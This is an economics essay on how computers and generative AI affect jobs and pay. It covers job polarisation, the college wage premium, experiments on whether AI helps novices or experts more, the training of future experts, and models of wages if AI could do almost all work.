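Routine tasks made up much of clerical and production work, which was mostly in the middle of the pay range. Many of the best-paid jobs consist of analysis and persuasion, which computers complement. Many of the worst-paid, such as cleaning, cooking and looking after people, require eyesight, dexterity and ordinary conversation, which computers could not replace and did little to improve. The theory therefore implies job polarisation, in which employment grows in high-paid and low-paid jobs and shrinks in middle-paid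 ones.

Something close to this happened in the United States. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found large employment gains at the top and bottom of the pay range between 2000 and 2010, and losses in the middle. The share of employment in blue-collar production jobs has fallen by about a fifth every decade since 1970. The share in office and administrative jobs fell by 12 per cent in the decade to 2012 and by 22 per cent in the decade to 2022. Care, cleaning and food service jobs grew quickly in the 2000s.

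"Ordinary" skills therefore cannot simply mean low skills. A bookkeeper in 1980 typically had more training than a hospital cleaner and earned more, but software could do much of the bookkeeper's work and almost none of the cleaner's. Brynjolfsson and McAfee understood this. McAfee told the Harvard Business Review's editors that the jobs easiest to computerise had usually been middle-class ones, and his first book with Brynjolfsson had described restaurant busboys as fairly safe. But their slogan about special and ordinary skills leaves out this distinction, and a reader could easily conclude that computers threatened the least skilled workers most.

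### Superstars

Brynjolfsson and McAfee also described a much smaller group of winners, the superstars of winner-take-all markets such as recorded music and software, where work costs almost nothing to copy. Even special skills may not be enough in these markets, because someone slightly better can serve every customer.

Brynjolfsson's evidence was about top incomes. He told Bernstein and Raman that the best-paid 1 per cent of Americans received two-thirds of all income growth between 2002 and 2007. The share of national income going to the top 0.01 per cent, one person in 10,000, doubled from 3 per cent in 1995 to 6 per cent in 2007, when members of this group had about 600 times the average income. Brynjolfsson said that changes at the top had dwarfed the growing gap between graduates and others in many industries.

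These figures show that top incomes soared, but they are weaker evidence about the cause. They stop in 2007, at the end of a boom in share prices, which swell the incomes of the rich. Brynjolfsson himself mentioned tax cuts and the growing size of companies as other reasons. Many of the top 1 per cent are senior executives, whose work cannot be copied like a song. Brynjolfsson had a separate argument for them. His research with Heekyung Kim found that companies that use information technology more intensively tend to pay their chief executives more. Technology may enlarge the effects of an executive's decisions, as he suggested, but companies that spend heavily on computers may also be large or fast-growing ones that would pay more anyway.

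Education explains only part of the growth in American wage inequality. Katz estimates that rising returns to education account for 75 per cent of that growth between 1980 and 2000, but only 33 per cent between 2000 and 2023. The other large component is growing inequality among graduates, particularly the rise of the top 1 per cent.

### Unions, minimum wages and trade

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank that emphasises workers' bargaining power, doubts that technology explains much of the change in pay. It argues that middle-wage occupations were already shrinking in the 1950s and 1960s, when pay grew quickly for everyone. This argument is only partly convincing, because the pace of change varied. An EPI table shows that high-wage occupations' share of employment rose from 20.9 per cent in 1959 to 34 per cent in 2007.

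| Period | Change in high-wage occupations' share of jobs, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1959–1969 | +1.5 |
| 1969–1979 | +2.8 |
| 1979–1989 | +4.1 |
| 1989–1999 | +3.7 |
| 1999–2007 | +1.0 |

The share grew fastest in the 1980s and 1990s, when the college premium was climbing. This fits the idea that computers were responsible, although it doesn't prove it.

The Economic Policy Institute's evidence on the 2000s is harder to answer. Its *Technological Change and Occupational Trends Do Not Explain Wage Inequality* reports that well-paid occupations did not increase their share of jobs between 2000 and 2007, so the labour market was not polarising before the financial crisis. According to its *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn't Present in the United States*, Autor, the economist most closely associated with the theory of job polarisation, reached the same conclusion about that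 decade. Deming and his co-authors found strong polarisation between 2000 and 2010, but their period includes the recession, which eliminated many middle-paid jobs in factories and construction. They also sorted occupations differently.

Pay and employment at the bottom did not move together either. In the 1990s, the share of jobs in low-wage service occupations was stable and their pay rose markedly. In the 2000s, that share grew faster than in any previous decade since 1950, but real pay fell. If technology had simply raised demand for these workers, their pay should have risen too. One possible explanation is that people who could no longer find office or factory work competed for service jobs. If so, computers would still be partly responsible, but skills they cannot replace may keep a person employed but not well paid.

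The EPI's economists also divided workers into more than 250 detailed occupations and found that most of the growth in wage inequality came from widening gaps between people in the same occupation. A theory about which occupations computers shrink does not explain why two accountants' pay would diverge. Changes in tasks within an occupation and superstar markets could each explain some of this, but neither idea predicts how large the gap should be.

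Critics offer several explanations other than computers. Equitable Growth's *A college degree is not the solution to U.S. wage inequality* objects that explaining inequality as a race between education and technology leaves out unions and the relative power of workers and employers. Vogel (2023), in *The Race Between Education, Technology, and the Minimum Wage*, concludes that the minimum wage plays a central role in the college premium. A higher minimum at first raises pay only for the lowest-paid workers, but over time the gains spread to people who earn more.

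Such changes can easily look like the effect of technology in the standard model, because D is whatever change in relative pay the number of graduates does not explain. Suppose that graduates earn 50 per cent more than others, and that inflation erodes the minimum wage and lowers other workers' average pay by 4 per cent. The premium rises to 56 per cent, and an economist using the model would record higher demand for graduates, even though technology had not changed. Trade can have a similar effect. Chinese imports reduced employment among Americans without a college education more than twice as much as among those with one. The model therefore cannot by itself show that technology raised the premium. Evidence from the industries that adopted computers fastest makes it likely that technology was a large part of the cause in the 1980s and 1990s, alongside slower growth in the number of graduates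 and weaker protection for low-paid workers.

### The premium stops rising

When *The Second Machine Age* appeared, the college premium was still close to its highest level on record. But it had been roughly flat for over a decade, even though Brynjolfsson and McAfee believed that computers were acquiring skills faster than ever.

Bengali and colleagues fitted the race model to the years from 1961 to 1996 and extended it to 2023. It predicted a premium of about 120 per cent, but the actual figure, adjusted for age and race, was 71 per cent. More people were getting degrees, particularly women, but the researchers attribute most of the difference to demand. Skill-biased technical change slowed, and employers found it easier to use people without degrees in place of graduates.

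A weakness of this explanation is that economists infer the slowdown from the premium they are trying to explain. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Labor Day 2025 the Great Crash of the Economists* (2025) treats the flat premium as evidence against the whole skill-bias hypothesis. That seems too strong, given the earlier evidence from computerising industries, but a theory that explains the 1980s by fast technical change and the 2010s by slow technical change needs an independent measure of how fast technology is changing.

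*The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2026) links the wage premium for graduates to the pace at which new technologies appear. The researchers used text to identify new technologies and track the skills each one required as it aged. They found that new technologies require educated workers at first, but less so once they become standard. The creation of new technologies sped up in the 1970s and tapered off in the 2000s. When the researchers put this history into a model, the premium rose by 32 per cent and began to fall back in the 2010s. They argue that graduates are better at learning unfamiliar technology, an advantage that lasts only while the technology is unfamiliar. If so, the special skill was the ability to learn new tools quickly, and its value depended on a steady supply of new tools.

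Job polarisation also ended. It was already weaker between 2010 and 2016 than in the decade before. Between 2016 and 2022, the employment shares of low-paid and middle-paid jobs each fell by about 2 percentage points, and the share of high-paid jobs rose by slightly more than 4, according to Deming and colleagues. Growth in low-paid service work had stalled in the early 2010s. Excluding health support jobs, such as home aides, employment in this work is now about the same as in the early 2000s. The share of employment in science, technology, engineering and mathematics has grown by more than half since 2010.

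This looks more like the simple story of skill upgrading than the 2000s did. Well-paid jobs were growing in number at the expense of all others, in line with Brynjolfsson and McAfee's slogan, but pay soon moved the other way.

### Low wages after 2020

As the economy reopened after the pandemic, employers struggled to fill low-paid jobs. Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023), in *The Unexpected Compression*, found that pay rose much faster at the bottom than in the middle or at the top, and that the college premium fell. They estimated that this reversed about a third of the growth since 1980 in the pay gap between high earners (the 90th percentile) and low earners (the 10th). Autor, Dube and McGrew (2024) lowered the estimate to about a quarter.

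The gains went mainly to young people without degrees who changed employers. In a tight labour market these workers could leave a badly paid job for a better one, so employers had to pay more to keep them. The San Francisco Fed's *Falling College Wage Premiums by Race and Ethnicity* (2023) likewise attributed the lower premium to faster pay growth among high school graduates, with no slowdown among college graduates.

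Computers were no less capable in 2022 than in 2019, so the episode is good evidence that the pay of workers with ordinary skills depends heavily on how hard employers have to compete for them. It contradicts the idea that technology had made falling pay inevitable for everyone without special skills. It does not contradict the routine-task account, because many of the workers who gained were in jobs, such as restaurant work, that computers had never been able to do.

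Dube reports in *The Wage Compression that Persisted* that low-paid workers still had most of their relative gains in November 2025. The gains look larger after adjusting for changes in workers' age, education and sex. However, real pay at the 10th percentile barely grew in 2025, and Dube thinks these workers' gains are the most vulnerable if hiring slows further.

Measures of the college premium differ for these years. Bengali and colleagues found that the premium had risen slightly since the pandemic. They suggest that their result may differ from other researchers' results because they used weekly pay, calculated from annual earnings, while the others used hourly pay from monthly surveys.

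The most recent estimate uses the monthly surveys. José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), estimate that the premium fell from about 87 per cent in 2022 to 78 per cent in 2026 (0.626 to 0.575 on a logarithmic scale). They calculate that relative demand for graduates has fallen for the first sustained period since their series begins in 1914. Since 2022, pay has grown more slowly in occupations more exposed to generative AI, which employ a disproportionate share of graduates. They estimate that this slower growth accounts for about 28 per cent of the drop in the premium, though they do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. Without it, the premium would have fallen to about 80 per cent. Marginal Revolution does not think AI is driving the change.

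## Does generative AI help the expert or the ordinary worker?

If the college premium has been falling since generative AI arrived, a degree may no longer be a good guide to which skills are special. Brynjolfsson and McAfee offered another guide in Chapter 12 of *The Second Machine Age*, which gives career advice. They expected people to keep an advantage in three mental skills: ideation, or coming up with new ideas; large-frame pattern recognition, or making sense of a situation from many kinds of information at once; and complex communication, such as persuading and explaining.

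They also described a 2005 chess tournament in which players could use any help they liked. Two amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The result suggests that skill at working with a machine can matter more than expertise in the subject. Economists have since tested that idea in customer service, consulting and programming, with mixed results.

### The list of lasting skills, twelve years on

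Brynjolfsson and McAfee supported their list with an example that is now out of date. They wrote that nobody had seen software that could create good software, and that attempts to make it had failed. AI now writes working software every day. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Those who adopted the full range of AI coding tools, including agents that work on their own, made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes to a program).

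Ideation is also less protected from automation than it was. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Erdős supplied the question, however, and people still choose most of the goals when they work with AI. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent Claude Code, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it. These figures describe how people use the agent, which may be capable of more.

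People have also lost some of their advantage over computers in communication, at least in short written exchanges, where customers now give better ratings to support staff who use AI. They seem to have kept the most advantage in large-frame pattern recognition, because it often depends on information that never reaches a computer. For example, a shop manager who sees customers pick up a coat and put it back knows something that a chatbot does not, unless she tells it.

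### What a call centre's best agents taught the rest

The best-known evidence that AI helps weaker workers most comes from a company that sells business software to small firms. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 of its customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answer technical questions by text chat. In late 2020 and early 2021 the company gave many of them an AI assistant that suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. On average they followed 38 per cent of the suggestions. Because the company could train only a few agents at a time, people on the same team got the assistant in different months, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those who did not.

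The AI assistant raised the number of problems that agents solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36 per cent, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not.

Managers decided who received the assistant first, so the comparison is not a true experiment. However, a small randomised pilot that gave 22 agents the assistant found effects of similar size. The study covers one firm and an early model, and the economists could not see what happened to pay or the number of jobs.

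The weakest call-centre agents gained most because the assistant had acquired tacit knowledge, such as when to ask a frustrated customer one more question before suggesting a fix, as well as codified knowledge, such as the steps for resetting a password. Earlier computers needed written rules, but the assistant learned from transcripts of past chats, in which the company had marked the work of its best agents. It could therefore pick up habits that those agents might not have been able to explain. Its suggestions passed these habits on to new agents, while the best agents were mostly shown what they already did.

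AI may be able to learn tacit knowledge from records of people using it, even if nobody can write down its rules. This knowledge is safer from AI when no such records exist.

In several early experiments, generative AI helped weaker workers more than stronger ones. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang in which ChatGPT narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker writers. Also in 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with consultants at Boston Consulting Group. According to Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, the quality of work improved by about 43 per cent for consultants who had started in the bottom half and by 17 per cent for those in the top half. But on a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 per cent less likely to get the right answer.

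AI can also narrow the performance gap between graduates and other people. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces et al. (2026) gave adults with different levels of education the same business problem. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher. With AI, the gap was 0.139, about a quarter as large. The gap persisted in a later exercise without AI, so the tool had improved the less educated group's results more than their abilities.

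The gap between the best and worst workers can also narrow because the best get worse. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a large randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, whose support staff handle several chats at once. The AI assistant diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. Staff with previously low ratings improved, but the top fifth received lower ratings than before, and more of their customers came back with the same problem within three days. These top staff spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant, which suggests that it disrupted a routine that had worked well.

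### Work where experts gain more

Generative AI is unusually well suited to call-centre problems, because many earlier customers have had the same problem and the agent soon learns whether the answer worked. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that AI gives the most consistent gains on structured tasks. When a task is ambiguous or depends on judgement, gaps between workers sometimes persist or widen.

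Columbia Business School describes an experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya, half of whom could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice over WhatsApp. The average effect was close to zero, but businesses that had been doing well improved by more than 15 per cent, and those that had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse. David Holtz, one of the researchers, said the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The difference was that struggling owners tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying more advertising, while successful ones chose the advice that suited their circumstances.

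In *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, Imas instead attributes the same result to low performers bringing the assistant harder and more open-ended problems. On either account, the help was less useful to people who could not judge what to do with it. The experiments that gave every participant the same well-defined task did not require that judgement.

The evidence is hardest to interpret for programming. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* (2026) reports on a study of about 160,000 GitHub developers up to the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37 per cent of their code and experienced ones for 27 per cent, yet only the experienced ones became more productive. Demirer and colleagues, whose data run to 2026, found that AI tools increased commits most among less active developers. The two results do not quite contradict each other,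 since an experienced programmer may not be very active on GitHub, and the tools had improved a great deal by 2026.

More code does not necessarily mean more finished software, though. The 180 per cent rise in commits came with a rise of only 30 per cent in releases, the versions that developers publish for people to use. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate that AI's output and human effort are very poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If code and checking start out equally important, that implies

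finished software = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × checking⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of checking stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent. The people who can check code well, who are usually experienced, become the scarce resource.

Expertise mattered in Anthropic's data too. Claude rated each user's knowledge of the task from the transcript and judged whether the session had succeeded. Novices had a success that the transcript could verify, such as code that passed its tests, in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people with intermediate knowledge or better. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up 19 per cent of the time and everyone else 5 to 7 per cent. The study has two weaknesses: Claude inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a user whose session went smoothly may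 have looked more expert than she was, and Anthropic sells the product it was studying.

Most of that gain came from moving from novice to intermediate, and little from becoming an expert. Being a programmer mattered even less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, and everyone else 29 per cent. Anthropic counts as an expert an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but knows exactly which rules a program for checking the accounts must follow. It does not count a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language.

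Experienced workers also seem to handle agents differently. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied tens of thousands of users of the coding tool Cursor. Schulz, in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Cursor's own account of the study, reports that companies merged 39 per cent more code changes into their programs after the agent became the default. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* adds that developers with about six and a half more years of experience were 6 per cent more likely to accept the agent's code. With the older autocomplete tools, less experienced developers accepted more. A study that watched people at work suggests that experienced workers don't accept more code simply because they check it less carefully. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals analysed data with an agent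 while thinking aloud. Experts broke the job into steps and questioned the results, whereas novices pasted in the task and accepted what came back. Both could produce work that looked finished, but experts were more likely to produce valid results that they could defend.

### Better novices, fewer vacancies

AI helps novices most, which could be one reason employers are hiring fewer of them. Suppose 135 novices each handle 10 cases a day, or 1,350 in total. If a tool raises each novice's output to 13.5 cases, roughly the gain for the least skilled call-centre agents, 100 novices can do all the work. The firm would still need all 135 only if it had 35 per cent more cases to handle. If its prices fell in step with its labour costs, that would require an elasticity of demand of 1.

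The firm does not have to sack anyone. Call centres lose about 60 per cent of their agents each year, according to an industry estimate in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. At that rate, 81 of the 135 novices leave within a year, and the firm hires 46 people instead of 81. An economist who measured the productivity of the remaining staff would find a large gain, but the data would not include the 35 people the firm would otherwise have hired.

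This explains how novices can benefit while entry-level hiring falls, but not why young workers have done worse than older ones. If an expert handles 20 cases a day with or without the tool, she used to do the work of two novices and now does the work of about one and a half. At unchanged wages, the firm should replace some experts with novices. But payroll records show a 19 per cent gap for young workers in exposed jobs and none for experienced ones.

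Part of the answer may be that beginners increasingly compete with AI instead of using it. The call-centre assistant of 2020 could only suggest replies for a person to send, whereas an agent in 2026 can take a task from start to finish. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be automating the easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring beginners, while making experienced staff more productive. That would fit their finding that the losses are in occupations where people delegate whole tasks to AI. It would also fit the bottleneck in software, where a firm may now need more reviewers and fewer people to write simple code. The experiments that found the largest gains for novices mostly tested older tools, and all studied people who already had the work.

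Much of the gap may also have other causes, such as remote work or the pandemic's effect on students, which would leave less of a conflict to explain.

### Which part of the job the machine takes

We cannot tell from productivity gains what happens to pay. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that this depends on whether machines take over the easy or the difficult parts of a job. They define expertise as the ability to do a task that most people cannot do without training. It raises pay by limiting how many people can do the work.

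If machines take over a job's easy tasks, workers spend their time on the difficult ones. Pay rises, but fewer people are qualified, so employment falls. If machines take over the difficult tasks, more people can do what remains, so employment rises and pay falls.

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work that computers could take over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and were left with more problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as checking prices and compiling records, and were left with counting, weighing and stocking shelves.

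| | 1980 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, number | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Accounting clerks, hourly pay after inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks, number | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |
| Inventory clerks, hourly pay after inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared government descriptions of each job's tasks in 1977 and 2018, and estimated that a task needed more expertise if its description used rarer, more specialised words. Occupations that lost expert tasks tended to fall behind in pay and gain workers, while those that lost easy tasks tended to gain in relative pay and lose workers.

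A change in demand cannot easily produce this pattern. Online shopping, for example, probably increased demand for inventory clerks, but that alone should have raised their pay. The figures for accounting clerks are more open to dispute. Average pay rises if the lowest-paid clerks leave, even if nobody gets a raise, and Autor and Thompson accept that firms may have needed fewer clerks because each one did more work.

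The model fits much of the evidence on AI. The call-centre assistant takes over part of the diagnosis, which was the expert part of the job, so more people can do the work and the pay premium for experience should shrink. Navigation software had a similar effect on London's taxi drivers. In software, AI may be removing the expert tasks from some people's work and the easy tasks from others'. For an accountant who wants a program, coding was the difficult task, and AI has removed it. For a software company, writing simple code was the easy part of a senior engineer's job and most of a junior's, so the work that remains requires more expertise. As a result, people who know another field may find programming easier to enter, while people who know only how to program may find it harder.

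Economists disagree about the overall effect on pay. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) built a model in which AI can automate tasks, make people better at them, or simplify them so that they need less skill. In all of their scenarios, from slow to rapid progress, AI raises average wages and narrows inequality, mainly through simplification. This fits the recent decline in the college premium. However, lower inequality among people with jobs would do little for graduates who cannot find one.

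### The right education

In 2015 Brynjolfsson said that people with "special technological skills or education" would do well, and a computer science degree seemed the obvious example of both. Students have since become less sure of its value. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures reported by Business Standard in October. Over two years, undergraduate programmes have lost 18 per cent of their students and graduate programmes 27 per cent, although total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly.

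Press reports link the fall in enrolment to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. This is plausible, but enrolment figures reflect only what students expect. The wider evidence on graduates is less gloomy. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026, though graduates who take jobs outside their field do not count as unemployed. Students who start a degree in 2026 will look for work around 2030, so today's vacancies are a poor guide for them. If enough people avoid the subject and demand holds up, those who study it could be in short supply.

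It is not clear what they should study instead. Anthropic's results favour knowledge of a field over knowledge of code, and suggest that a working grasp of the field is enough to get most of the benefit. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, got a different result when they randomly assigned people to study a technical subject on their own, with or without a language model. The ability to get useful answers from the model, filter them and check them predicted who gained most from it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who were bad at this gained little, and some did worse than they would have without AI.

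The chess amateurs of 2005 would have done well on that test. But it is hard to filter and check answers without knowing the subject, at least in work like running a business, where wrong answers are not obvious. Students may need both skills, and employers used to teach much of the subject knowledge.

### Who trains the next experts?

Firms have traditionally trained beginners partly in exchange for routine work. Suppose a trainee costs $60,000 a year for two years and does routine work worth $50,000 a year, so training her costs the firm a net $20,000. Afterwards she produces work worth $90,000 a year and earns $75,000, and the firm recovers its money in 16 months. If AI can do the same routine work for $10,000 a year, her work as a trainee is worth only that much, and the net cost of training her rises to $100,000, which takes nearly seven years to recover. She may well have left by then,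 because a rival with no training costs to recover can afford to offer her more.

No single firm has much reason to worry about the consequences, and they take a long time to appear. In a stable profession of 400 people with forty-year careers, for example, ten people join and ten retire each year. If only eight join each year from now on, the number with at least ten years' experience stays at 300 for a decade before it begins to fall. Healthy employment among experienced workers today therefore does not show that the supply of experts is secure.

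AI might also make training much cheaper. If it cut the trainee's two years to eight months, as the call-centre assistant cut the time new agents took to match experienced ones, training her would cost about $33,000, even though her routine work was worth so little. There is some evidence that the call-centre agents learned from the assistant. When it broke down, those who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely.

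*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who coded with agents to people who coded with chatbots. Agents made the initial task faster or more accurate and eliminated the advantage of participants with stronger backgrounds. But most of the gains disappeared when participants had to extend the program without an agent. Those who had prompted agents and reviewed the code also understood the program less well than those who had written code themselves.

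The difference may lie in how much the learner still had to do. Call-centre agents ignored most of the suggestions, wrote many replies themselves and soon saw how the customer reacted, whereas a coding agent can do the whole task while the user watches. In the experiment by Cruces et al., people who relied heavily on AI did well on the main task, but they did much better in the follow-up if they had also stayed engaged with the work. An employer could require such engagement, for example by making trainees draft a solution before they see the AI's. This would slow them down at first, which a firm under pressure to save money may not accept.

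AI developers may have their own reason to want more experts. The call-centre assistant was useful because it had learned from the best agents. By the end of the study, even those agents were following its suggestions more often, although this made their chats slightly worse. If fewer people develop good methods of their own, later versions will have fewer good examples to learn from.

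## Would people still have jobs if AI could do almost all work?

In *The Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee asked readers to imagine a company that sells androids able to do everything a human worker can do, including building more androids. The androids cost very little to buy and almost nothing to run. Output soars, and prices fall close to the cost of raw materials. Employers have no reason to hire people, and new industries create no jobs for them because their founders use androids too. All income goes to the people who own androids, land or other assets, while everybody else earns nothing because they have only their labour to sell and it is worthless.

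*Into The Future*, an extract from the book in Outlook Business, includes a version in which the androids can do everything except cook. Human cooks keep their jobs, but everyone who lost other work now wants to be a cook, so restaurants can cut pay and still fill every vacancy. Brynjolfsson and McAfee assumed that the total hours of cooking would stay the same. In a town of 1,000 workers with 30 cooks, the other 970 would be competing for those 30 jobs. Wages fall in both versions, in the first because an android is cheaper than any worker and in the second because there are too many workers for the remaining jobs.

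Lower wages make workers poorer only if prices fall by less. Suppose a baker makes four loaves an hour and earns $20, and each loaf needs $1 of wheat. A loaf costs $6, so an hour's pay buys 3.3 loaves. An android then does the same work for $1 an hour, and competition cuts the baker's pay to $1. A loaf now costs $1.25, so an hour's pay buys 0.8 of a loaf. If wheat were free, an hour's pay would buy four loaves both before and after. She is poorer only because wheat still costs $1, since growing it takes land, which androids cannot make.

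In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) makes a general form of this argument. Workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and go on producing for each other as before, so their total pay should not fall below what they could earn there. He accepts that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land, energy or other scarce resources. Even then, he notes, the combined income from wages and those resources would rise. But that would not help people who own no land.

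### Workers and horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief expected the role of people in production to shrink as the role of horses had. Brynjolfsson and McAfee returned to this comparison in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even though railways had replaced the stagecoach and the telegraph had replaced the Pony Express. After cars and tractors arrived, the number fell to about 3 million by 1960.

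The comparison with horses weakens the usual claim that unlimited human wants guarantee work. Americans wanted far more transport in 1960 than in 1900, but engines supplied it instead of horses. Brynjolfsson and McAfee joked that an economist in the early 1900s could have dismissed worries about horses as the "lump of equine labor fallacy". A horse is also worth keeping only while its work covers the cost of its feed, and growing feed takes land, as growing the baker's wheat does.

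Brynjolfsson and McAfee nevertheless thought that people were in a better position than horses. People want to be served by other people, and they could still do many things that machines could not. They can also own capital, vote and revolt. In 2015 Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought it unlikely that machines could take over from human labour within ten years, and they were right. Over a longer period they saw "a real possibility" that there would not be enough work that only people could do or that customers wanted people to do.

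### Comparative advantage guarantees a use, not a living

Economists often answer the android story with comparative advantage, David Ricardo's explanation of why two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system with a robot body can write 60 reports or cook 20 meals, while a person can write one report or cook four meals. The AI gives up three reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a quarter of a report. Both gain if the person cooks and swaps each meal for one report.

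The comparative advantage argument works while the AI's time is limited. If a firm can run another copy for 40 cents an hour, and each copy cooks 20 meals an hour, nobody will pay more than 2 cents for a meal. A person who cooks four meals an hour then earns at most 8 cents an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in cooking, but she cannot pay rent on that wage.

Restrepo adds that Ricardo's principle does not require both countries to specialise. If one is large enough, it makes both goods and sets their prices. In his model, AI is the large country, and the most that any worker can earn is

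highest wage = price of computing × computing needed to replace the worker

The wage does not reach zero, because computing power always has some other use.

### When the last human tasks become precious

A more hopeful argument is that the tasks machines cannot do become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. Suppose a consultant's report takes nine hours of research and one hour of judgement, and sells for $1,000, so she earns $100 an hour. If AI does the research for almost nothing, she can finish ten reports in the same ten hours. Even if the price of a report halves, she earns $500 an hour.

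*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the industrial age in similar terms. Labour was the bottleneck, and average pay rose to about 20 times what people need to subsist. But the consultant's gains depend on customers wanting many more reports, and on few others being able to supply the judgement. The researchers who have lost their jobs will try to learn to supply it, and AI may eventually supply it too.

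Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, calculated when the gains end. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task people can. In their model, an economy needs all its tasks in roughly fixed proportions, and machines can do those below a certain level of complexity. The table applies their formula to an economy with plentiful machines, at ten units of capital per worker. Output and wages both equal 1 when machines can't do any tasks.

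| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 per cent | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 82 per cent | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 90 per cent | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91 per cent or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

Automation greatly benefits workers until machines can do about four-fifths of tasks. Wages then fall by 85 per cent as machines become able to do another 9 per cent of tasks. By that point, so many people are competing for the few remaining human tasks that some have to do work machines can also do, for no more than it would cost to use a machine. Years of rising pay would therefore be poor evidence that pay will keep rising.

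More machinery postpones the fall. With 100 units of capital for each worker, wages would not drop to the machine's level until machines could do 99 per cent of tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment, and they simulated four versions of it:

- If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never finish, wages rise indefinitely, at about the pace of the past century.
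- If machines can do everything within 20 years, output grows far faster than that, but wages collapse.
- If they can do everything within five years, growth is faster still and wages collapse sooner.
- If AI quickly automates a large share of work but leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse and then recover as investment catches up.

New kinds of work can protect wages in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, but not in Korinek and Suh's. Korinek and Suh divide work into pieces so small that any new job is a new combination of old pieces, so it is safe from automation only if machines cannot do some of those pieces. It is a strong assumption that all new work can be broken down this way. The outcome depends on how the difficulty of the remaining tasks is distributed, which nobody knows.

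In the model, everybody who wants a job has one, however low the wage. In practice, wages that low could leave people without work, like the inspector who competed with the camera. The model also has a single representative household that owns all the machines and does all the work, so it does not become poor when wages collapse.

### "We won't be missed"

Restrepo models an economy after AGI arrives. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that computing power grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which must keep expanding for the economy to grow, from supplementary work, which need not. His examples of bottleneck work include energy, food and science, while supplementary work might include hospitality, crafts and the work of academic economists.

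In this model, AI eventually takes over all the bottleneck work, because otherwise a fixed number of people would hold back a growing economy. People may keep some supplementary work, but only because they are paid too little for replacing them to be worthwhile. Output grows with computing power, wages stop growing with output, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

Restrepo also shows that total wages end up higher than in an economy with no computing at all. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh, since wages at full automation in the table above are no lower than in an economy without machines, though still far below their peak. Total wages in Restrepo's model can also drop suddenly along the way if firms automate tasks as soon as AI learns to do them, but they rise smoothly if a shortage of computing power slows automation.

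His figures give a rough timescale. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ as of early 2023, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If capacity doubled every year, it would take 16 to 23 years to match 8 billion brains, at which point labour's share could be at most half. This could happen much sooner if AI needs fewer operations than a brain to do the same work.

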